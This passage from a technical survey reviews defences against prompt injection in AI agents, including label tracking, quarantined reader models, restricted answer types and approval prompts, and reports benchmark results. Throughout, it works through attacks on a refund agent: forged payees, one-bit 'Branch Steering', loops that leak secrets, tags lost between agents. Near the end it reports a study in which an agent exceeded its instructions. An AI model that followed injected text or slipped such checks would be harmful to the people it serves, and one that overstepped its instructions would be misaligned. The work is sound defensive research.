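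Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

For the supplier request, the agent fetches the email, gets the address from the second model, and proposes `add_payee` with that address as its argument. The agent's main model has read nothing untrusted, so the call has the label T, but the argument has the label U. The first policy therefore blocks the write. But Costa and colleagues used a weaker version of this policy in their experiments, which ignores the arguments' labels. The weaker version would put the forged address on the list, because it stops a call-level attacker but not a value-level one.

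### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The difference between the two agents then lies in how much work they can still do. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks they completed when there was no attack:

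| Model | Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | Ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | Ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
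| o1 | FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted data let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, which made better use of the variables. The exception was travel, where most tools may run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate refusals, as in several banking tasks where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

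The absence of successful attacks depends partly on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the transaction amounts, which were labeled trusted, and it changed the password because one of them was large. Anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the same change.

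### FIDES in Microsoft's products

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced a version of FIDES for Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental and off by default. Developers label the data each tool returns and can declare that a tool such as `write_file` does not accept untrusted input. If a call breaks a policy, the framework blocks it or asks the user.

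The release treats a tool without labels as trusted. If the shop's developer forgot to label the email tool, Ana's email would enter the agent as trusted data and pass every integrity check. Microsoft asked developers whether unlabeled tools should be untrusted by default.

Microsoft later extended the idea to other software. It says programs can now pass labels to each other in the metadata of MCP messages, and GitHub's MCP server can label what it returns. The server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This rule is convenient but imprecise, since an employee may paste a customer's bug report into a private repository. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for labels that must be turned on in a setting. It enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools and for no other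 MCP servers.

### Labelling what the model writes

A language model's output doesn't show which parts of the context influenced it, so FIDES treats every message as having influenced every answer. This is safe if the input labels are correct, but it blocks a lot of harmless work. For example, if the owner asks for a limit of 200 while the context includes an unrelated email, the resulting call is labeled untrusted.

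A more permissive approach keeps only the labels of messages that influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of messages from which the model gives a similar answer. The system then regenerates the answer from that set alone and gives the new answer that set's label. If the set leaves out Ana's email, the new answer cannot quote or obey it, although the email may still have affected which messages the system kept. RTBAS, which Costa and colleagues also describe, estimates influence from the model's internal attention scores or by asking another model. If the estimate is wrong, an attacker's value can get a trusted label.

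Some systems trace each argument of a tool call separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. The paper's system, PACT, assigns each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. A target, such as a recipient or a payee, must come from a trusted source, while content may come from anywhere. This rule would block the supplier's forged address even if the rest of the call were trusted.

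PACT has to determine the role of each argument and the origin of its value. When the experimenters supplied the correct roles and origins for 17 test scenarios, PACT made no mistakes. When it had to identify them itself for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. It looks for exact matches first, then applies rules, and uses a language model for cases that are still unclear, so the model becomes part of the trusted base.

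On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest models tested and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% for CaMeL. For the two other models, Fan and colleagues give the share of attacks stopped as 96.3% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. In a smaller controlled test, PACT stopped only 80% of attacks when it did not keep a record of each value's origin between tool calls.

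Checking a tool call's arguments also doesn't cover the decision to make the call. If the refund agent had a tool called `remove_limit` that took no arguments, Ana could email the agent and ask it to call the tool, and PACT would have no arguments to check. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks like this, in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records an origin for each argument and each memory record. It detects a protected value, such as a password, if the model has encoded it in one of a fixed list of ways, but not if the model has paraphrased, translated or split it into pieces. Before each call, PACE checks whether untrusted data could have reached a dangerous action and, separately, whether the user's request authorises the action.

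The proofs about PACE hold only if it keeps every block that the first check imposes. The version that Li and colleagues tested could lift a block if the second check passed, so it lacked the full guarantee. That version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14 more. An analysis of 1,167 cases attributed most of the improvement to the second check and less to tracing origins.

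### Finding the source afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which traces influence after the agent has finished. For each sensitive call in the agent's log, it looks for signs of untrusted text in the arguments:

1. It adds a unique marker to each untrusted source and checks whether the marker appears in the call.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the call share.
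3. It compares their meanings numerically, first for the whole source and then for short pieces of it.
4. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source.

The fourth step can detect when an email makes the agent choose a different tool, even if none of that tool's arguments come from the email. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

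This comparison is unfair to FIDES. FIDES is designed to assume influence whenever untrusted text is in the context, so many of its "false alarms" are intended behaviour. The FIDES baseline also flagged nothing on 4 of the 20 agent frameworks in the test, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it was not working properly there.

NeuroTaint would find Ana's influence only after the limit had changed. This finding could still help the owner decide which settings and memories to restore after an attack.

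### Influence through a skipped write

Labels usually follow data from one place to another, but untrusted input can also determine whether a write happens. Suppose the owner wants the agent to lower the refund limit if an email reports fraud:

```text
limit = 100                    -- trusted
if email reports fraud:        -- the condition is untrusted
    limit = 50                 -- limit becomes untrusted
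```

If the email reports fraud, the limit becomes 50 and its label becomes U. Otherwise the assignment doesn't run, so the limit stays at 100 with the label T, although the email determined this outcome too. A system that updates labels only for the lines that run cannot detect the email's influence in the second case.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a gap of this kind in CaMeL. They also object that FIDES does not track secrets through control flow. Someone who can see which tools a FIDES agent calls, and in what order, may learn about the private data behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit in their original FIDES paper, but argued that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer call a tool that might write anything public.

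Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to give the stronger guarantee. Its programs can send a prompt to a model, fork a conversation so that later messages do not affect the original, or clear a conversation. The model may return code, which runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. LLMbda also labels the current point in the program, and this label becomes untrusted inside any branch that depends on untrusted data. A program cannot change trusted state from such a branch. In the fraud example, this rule would stop the program at `limit = 50`, so the limit would be 100 in every run that finishes.

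Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that this works for every LLMbda program, including programs that run model-written code. The theorem has to allow for random model output and for runs that never finish, for example because a label check stops them.

Take two versions of the untrusted email, and let *μ*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) be the probabilities that a run finishes with the trusted result *x*. The theorem states that there is a function *ω* with

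*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every *x*, and ∑ *ω*(*x*) ≤ 1.

If every run finishes, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω*, and the email has no effect on the trusted result. If some runs do not finish, the two distributions can differ by at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing:

½ ∑ |*μ*(*x*) − *ν*(*x*)| ≤ ½ (*d*(*μ*) + *d*(*ν*)),

where *d* is the probability that a run does not finish. If 2% of runs stop with one email and 4% with the other, the left-hand side is at most 0.03. The probability of any single limit can then differ by at most 4 percentage points.

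The proof covers only what happens inside the label system. In CaMeL, an ordinary loop outside that system restarts the program after a refusal. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can keep trying can recover the whole secret.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. This is some evidence that an agent can have the stronger guarantee and still be useful, though it comes from a single setting.

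### Labels on saved memory

An agent's memory can carry an attacker's text from one session to the next. Suppose Ana's email leads the refund agent to save the note "finance has approved refunds of 5,000 dollars". The label U exists only in the running program, so if the agent saves only the text, the label is lost when the session ends. In Agent Framework's first release, an unlabelled memory tool would return the note as trusted data in the next session.

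Cai and colleagues test a similar case, in which an agent stores a confidential forecast from an outside document and another session uses it in a report three days later. FIDES, as they ran it, could not connect the two sessions. NeuroTaint saves the label next to the memory entry and restores it when the agent reads the entry.

Saving a label with each memory entry lets the agent keep acting on instructions that the owner asked it to remember. It couldn't do so under the simpler remedy of treating everything in memory as untrusted. However, the labels then become privileged state too. If they are in a file that the agent's general file tool can edit, Ana can use her next email to ask the model to change U to T.

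Untrusted text can also return to the agent through another program. The refund agent might copy part of Ana's email into the shop's customer database, and a later session might read it as the shop's own record. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires copied text to keep a record of its origin and to count as untrusted again whenever a component that can act reads it.

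GAAP, an environment for personal assistants by Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, handles the same problem for secrets. It keeps three permanent stores:

- **Private data.** Each item, such as a passport number, has a name that also serves as its label.
- **Permissions.** GAAP asks the user before an item goes to a new recipient, and remembers the answer for later tasks.
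- **Disclosures.** GAAP records which items each outside service has received.

A user might give an airline their passport number at check-in and later ask the agent to send the airline's confirmation to a friend. The disclosure record shows that the confirmation might contain the passport number, so GAAP checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the number. In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data, and agents' task success fell by at most 10%.

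GAAP does not protect integrity, so it would not stop Ana from raising the refund limit. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining it with a system that does protect integrity. A developer could keep the same kind of record for integrity, noting which outside services have received untrusted text and treating their later answers as untrusted.

### Endorsement

The labels correctly block the supplier's address, but the owner may have good reason to accept it. Endorsement raises such a value from U to T. Because this is the step an attacker most wants to control, the decision to endorse must not depend on untrusted data. The owner can endorse the address on a page that the agent cannot reach. A program that reads only trusted data can also endorse it, for instance by comparing the address with the shop's signed contracts. The model cannot endorse it after reading the email, because the email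 is untrusted and could influence the decision.

Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool applies the corresponding rule to secrets. The agent may share a message with more people than the message's label allows if the agent's context is trusted; otherwise, a person has to decide whether to share it.

An endorsement should also be narrow. In Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, trusted code checks a value and issues a "typed release" that is valid for one field of one action. A model may suggest the value but cannot issue the release. For example, if an error log contains a file path, a release may let the agent use the path as the file to edit, but not as a command name. The word "approved" in the same log cannot fill the field that records whether someone approved the action. In 400 coding trials, CXI allowed no unauthorised action, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely.

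PACT has a similar certificate, which names the check it overrides and the roles it covers, and sets a maximum level of trust. The certified value keeps the record of its original source, so a later check can still detect that it came from an email. LLMbda has an `endorse` command, which a reviewer can search for in the program. LLMbda's proof shows that endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets.

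FIDES can endorse a value based on how much information it can carry. The second model can be restricted to answering yes or no, and a policy may accept the answer even though it came from an untrusted email. A single yes or no can hardly contain an injected instruction, but it can still be false, which matters if the question is whether Ana's order arrived broken. FIDES also gives a combination of yes-or-no answers the same label as a single one, even though thirteen of them can encode any number up to 8,191. Costa and colleagues did not use this form of endorsement in their AgentDojo tests.

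A system could also endorse a document after a classifier finds no injection in it. The classifier would then be part of the trusted base, and a document whose injection it missed would pass every later check as trusted data.

An owner who sees only the forged address may be fooled into approving it, just as with a guard. But an agent that tracks labels can also show that the address came from an email and who appeared to send it, which gives the owner a reason to phone the supplier before approving.

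## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

FIDES hides untrusted text from its main model in variables, but the model can open one when a task seems to need it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a stricter design that never shows untrusted text to the model that chooses the tools. The design splits an assistant into two language models. The planning model takes the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools.

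Suppose the refund agent works this way, and the shop's owner again asks it to add a supplier's address from an email. As in FIDES, the planning model refers to stored text only by name. It prompts the quarantined model to find the address in `$email-1`, then calls `add_payee($address-1)`. The program replaces `$address-1` with the stored address.

The email might also contain an instruction to raise the refund limit to 5,000. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it has no tool that could change the limit.

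The developer must ensure that the quarantined model has no tools. In TACIT, Odersky and colleagues present the model to the agent's programs as a function that takes text and returns text, and the compiler checks that this function uses no capabilities. The compiler cannot check that the model keeps no state between questions, so the surrounding software has to ensure that one email does not affect the answer about the next.

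### Fixed actions and open values

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. With control-flow integrity, the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. With data-flow security, untrusted data also cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide the conditions. The dual-model pattern provides only control-flow integrity. It stops a call-level attacker from adding a call to `change_setting`, but a value-level attacker can still get a forged address onto the payee list.

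Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw two years after Willison's proposal. Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and a file of meeting notes contains Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the planning model then sends the document there.

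Private data can escape in a similar way. Dongol analyses an agent that gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the model's reply to the attacker. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes in its reply. The attacker does not need to add a call, because the plan already includes one that sends the reply.

### CaMeL's interpreter

The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, addressed the problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. As Willison explains, CaMeL's planning model writes the whole task as a program before any tool runs. It uses a restricted form of Python, since language models already write Python well. The program for the supplier request might be:

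```python
email = get_latest_email("supplier")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the payment address in {email}",
    output_schema=EmailStr,          # the answer must be an email address
)
add_payee(address)
```

CaMeL parses this program into a tree and executes it node by node with its own interpreter instead of the ordinary Python one. This interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on. Here `address` depends on `email`, so `address` is untrusted too.

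*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of tag that the interpreter attaches to each value. Sources record where the value came from, and readers record who may see it. A calendar event's readers depend on its invitees, and its description may be trusted if the user wrote it but not if someone else did.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the call's arguments and their tags. One of CaMeL's policies for the AgentDojo benchmark allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. A policy for the payee list could have the same form:

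```python
def add_payee_policy(args):
    if is_trusted(args["address"]):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The address does not come from the owner.")
```

The policy denies the call with the forged address, and CaMeL can ask the owner what to do.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and its designers call its tags capabilities. Unlike a capability token such as `LimitSetter`, a CaMeL tag only describes a value and gives no one any power. A policy checks the tag to determine whether a call may proceed, much like a runtime guard that checks labels. An attacker gains nothing by copying a tag, but benefits if a developer mistags a tool's output or writes a policy that misses a case. CaMeL's trusted base therefore includes every tool's tags and policies, as well as the interpreter.

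Because the whole plan exists before any of it runs, other software can inspect it first. CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a sequence of calls, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search every path through them. If some path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which revises the plan. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies for tools with side effects. Most of the others depend on facts unknown before the run, such as who can read a shared file.

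### How much work CaMeL completes

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, a figure from early 2025. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the benchmark without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the other tasks, the plan ran but did not do what the user had asked, both with CaMeL alone and with CaMeLoT added. A stronger planning model would probably avoid some of these failures. Both systems also blocked 17 tasks, and a stronger model would not help with any of these that require an action the policies forbid.

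Planning in advance is harder when the agent cannot predict what it will find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

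They tested this version on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. It solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The paper's abstract reports the higher figure, which applies only if someone can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. Planning everything in advance may also partly explain why CaMeL trails ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks.

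An adaptation of CaMeL may not protect an agent as well as the original does. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control for agents that work through a command shell, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task for each version. The control made almost no difference to how often attacks succeeded, though the paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. One possible reason for the result is that fixing the sequence of tools achieves little when one of them can run any command.

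### Influence that the tags miss

A plan can reveal a secret without passing it as an argument. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number. The requests are identical, but the owner of the page can learn n by counting them. Errors and running time can reveal secrets too.

A similar loop can threaten privileged state. Suppose the owner asks the agent to raise the refund limit by 10 dollars for every complaint that arrives this week. The argument to each call, 10, is trusted, but Ana can control the number of calls. By sending 490 complaints, she could raise the limit from 100 dollars to 5,000.

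Dongol's proofs show that tags which follow only data can be too strict for one plan and too weak for another. In the example with the private notes, adding such tags makes the agent secure, but the monitor then refuses every reply, even one that uses nothing from the notes, because the quarantined model had the notes as input. In the next example, the plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the message passes the tag check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, which tells the attacker something about them. CaMeL's designers meant its STRICT mode to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions they depend on, but Dongol does not model that mode.

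Tags can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised the result with its quarantined model, and asked a notification agent to send the summary on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents' planning models never saw it, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treats requests as trusted, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

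The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted request and the untrusted data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model reads only the request. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark hardly distinguishes the last two, so the planted database instruction is better evidence that protecting each agent separately is not enough. None of these agents had policies on tool-call arguments, so the tests measured only control-flow integrity.

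### Simple answers for the planner

Some agents cannot plan without information from untrusted text. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs has to know what the bug reports describe. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the planning model receive the quarantined model's answers only as integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They argue that an attacker cannot express an instruction in any of these types. The quarantined model can still produce free text, which the program stores without showing it to the planning model.

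They built three agents with this method, which they call type-directed privilege separation. The table compares each agent without and with it:

| Agent | What the planning model receives | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | two integers for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging meetings | a list of proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
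| Fixing bugs | a file number and line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The shopping agent asks the quarantined model to score each review for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. It then gives the planning model the median of each score and the number of reviews. One dishonest review can barely move a median, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set it.

The calendar agent needs only the proposed times to find a free slot. It copies the meeting's description into the calendar without showing it to the planning model. This protects the current conversation, but another agent that reads the calendar later would have to treat the description as untrusted.

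The bug-fixing agent lost about 70% of its success rate. Its quarantined model reads the report, finds the faulty code, and passes on only the location, using a number for the file because a file name is text. The planning model must then repair the code without access to the users' complaints. This method suits tasks whose essential facts fit into a few numbers or choices, but the facts in many bug reports do not.

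Numbers can carry instructions if the program does not limit their size and quantity. For example, the line numbers 115, 101 and 116 are the character codes for "set". A planning model is unlikely to decode a list of line numbers and obey it, but a numeric type alone does not prevent this. The program can reduce the risk by rejecting line numbers that do not exist in the file and limiting how many it accepts.

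### A bound in bits

L3M's developers describe a reader that can return only three answers. Eisenach and colleagues consider an agent that sorts bug reports and needs to know whether a public web page describes a fault in a particular component. Instead of reading the page, the agent calls a small program:

1. The program fetches the page and starts a new subagent that has no access to the project's files or the network.
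2. It gives the subagent the page and one question.
3. It converts the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". A crash, a timeout or any other reply counts as "unclear".
4. It passes this one word to the first agent, and L3M discards the subagent.

Assume the worst case, in which the page's author controls the subagent completely. The author can then choose one of three words. A choice among *m* possibilities conveys at most log₂ *m* bits of information, so each call gives the author at most

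log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

of influence over the first agent. After *n* calls there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of answers, and the bound is *n* log₂ 3 bits. It holds even if each question depends on the previous answers, because every call multiplies the number of possible sequences by at most three.

| Calls | Possible sequences | Bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 31.7 |
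| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 158.5 |

Eight calls give enough combinations of answers to select any whole-dollar refund limit up to 5,000. Three calls can select any letter of the alphabet, so 300 calls could spell out a 100-letter instruction. This would require an agent to combine the answers in an unusual way, but a developer who relies on the bound should also limit the number of calls, especially if the model chooses the questions.

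The bound assumes that the agent learns nothing from how long a call takes or how it fails. It also assumes that the agent never fetches the page by another route, which would expose it directly to the injected text.

### One false answer

A small number of bits can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the owner tells the refund agent to raise the limit to 5,000 if the finance department has approved it. A planning model that has read only this request might write:

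```python
approved = ask_reader(
    "Does this email show that finance approved a higher limit?",
    email,
)                                     # True or False
if approved:
    change_setting("limit", 5000)
```

Ana claims in her email that finance has approved the change. The quarantined model returns `True`, the limit rises to 5,000, and Ana can get her 4,800 dollars, although the answer is only one bit and contains no instruction. Ana may not need an injection, because a quarantined model that is working as intended could still return `True` if it accepts her claim.

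Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, because the planning model wrote the call to `change_setting`. Tags that track only data flow do not prevent it either, because `"limit"` and `5000` are constants from the trusted plan, like the 1 and 0 in Dongol's example.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack, which they call Branch Steering, on their computer-using agent. The agent's plan included a step to find and close cookie notices. An advertisement contained a fake notice, the quarantined model returned its position, and the agent clicked on it, which opened the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's underlying code and with a second model, but neither check reliably stopped such attacks.

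Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop deception. In their example, an agent trades shares based on social media posts, and an attacker misleads it with many false complaints about a company. Eisenach and colleagues likewise note that their bound does not make an answer correct.

The developer of the refund agent can guard against the false answer by using a system that also labels conditions, as LLMbda does. Such a system would block the write unless the owner endorsed the answer. The developer could also have the plan check for approval in the finance department's records, which Ana cannot edit, instead of relying on her email.

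A third option is to let the quarantined model's answers trigger only actions with an acceptable worst case. Suppose the model judges whether an order arrived broken, and a yes leads to a refund of at most 100 dollars. If each order can be refunded only once, false claims about 30 orders can cost the shop at most 3,000 dollars. For privileged state, the developer can allow an answer to reduce the agent's powers but never to extend them. A report of fraud could then lower the refund limit to 50 dollars without approval. A stranger who invented a fraud could make refunds less convenient but could not raise the limit.

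## The cost in refused work, approvals and programming effort

Protecting the refund limit means that the shop loses work when the agent refuses a legitimate action, the owner spends time answering the agent's questions, and the developer has to write and maintain policies, tokens or types. A design can shift these burdens from one person to another. For example, an agent can ask the owner about an action instead of refusing it, and a developer who labels data more precisely can spare the owner some of those questions.

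### Refusals and questions

Most benchmarks count only refusals, and by that measure protection appears to block a lot of work. ELBA, for example, lost about a third or more of its Slack tasks because of its policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that this is an uneven comparison, because the protected agent has to finish without help while the unprotected one takes every action freely, even where a real product would usually stop it and ask the user first.

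The paper therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes with a given number of approvals. Suppose there are *n* tasks, and let *v*ᵢ be the number of tool calls in task *i* that break a policy and so need approval. Then

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals at all. The approval load is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. The table gives both for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

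| Agent | Completed without approval | Approval load |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA, the paper's own planner | 59.1% | about 17 |

The first two agents complete the same share of tasks when approvals are unlimited. Labels therefore save work for an owner who would otherwise have to approve every payment.

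### RTBAS

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, designed an agent that asks the user only when labels cannot settle whether a call is safe. The developer labels the parts of each tool result and sets a policy for each tool. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. A screener estimates which parts of the context the model needs for its next step.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts, and hides every part whose label is more restrictive than the result.
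3. The model proposes a tool call from what it can still see.
4. If the combined label satisfies the tool's policy, the call runs. Otherwise RTBAS asks the user.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to set the refund limit to 200 while Ana's email is in the context. The screener should find that only the owner's message is relevant, so RTBAS hides the email and makes the change without confirmation. If the owner asks the agent to do what the email says, the email has to stay in the context, and RTBAS asks for confirmation.

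The screener, which uses either a second language model or attention scores, can be wrong. A mistake causes an unnecessary question or hides something the agent needed, but it does not give Ana's text a trusted label, because the parts that the screener left out never reach the model.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving private data to measure unnecessary questions. An agent that confirmed every call asked needlessly in 29.7% of cases, compared with 8.1% for RTBAS with the language-model screener and 16.2% with the attention screener. Both versions also failed to ask in 10.8% of cases where they should have. (The paper's written definitions of these two error rates are swapped, but its discussion makes clear which is which.)

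In the AgentDojo tests of RTBAS, the experimenters skipped every call that needed confirmation. RTBAS stopped all attacks that broke its policies, but it did not track one injection because the experimenters had labelled the text containing it as the user's own. Without attacks, it completed 7% to 10% less work than an unprotected agent. It completed only 22% to 33% of Slack tasks, because many of them require acting on untrusted web pages. The screeners raised the time for a banking task from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7, and the price from 1.5 cents to about 3.

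### PRUDENTIA

FIDES checks policies that its planning model has no information about, so the model may choose a plan that the checks will block. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asked for a password reset link, but the model could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones and failed to return the right link.

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by showing the model each tool's policy and the context's current label. It also requires the model, before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it will make afterwards. It then lets the model either ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted, or open it without endorsement and ask the user about later calls one by one.

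If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the agent only has to summarise the email, no later call needs approval, so it is better to open the email without asking.

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA reduced the approval load from FIDES's 36.8 to 19.2, or from roughly one approval request for every two completed tasks to one for every four. Completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks there were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

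Endorsing a whole email is riskier than approving each call separately. Suppose a supplier's email lists ten addresses to add to the payee list, and an attacker has inserted an eleventh line telling the agent to raise the refund limit. Once the owner endorses the email, the agent's context remains trusted, so the policy also allows the call to `change_setting`. Separate approvals would have shown the owner that call. PRUDENTIA assumes that the user would notice an attack, and leaves the design of the approval screen to future work.

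### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others.

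Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a language-model classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

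Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and on how much they trusted it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

Asking people to set rules in advance may reduce approval prompts without stopping them from approving actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people who were asked about every action. But they chose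 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The agent exceeded its instructions without any attacker being involved. The study does not establish why the rule-writers were more permissive.

### Approval by habit

A protected agent relies on its owner to endorse a value, on the assumption that the owner decides independently of the untrusted email. If the owner approves every request, the value becomes whatever the email led the agent to request, as if there were no check.

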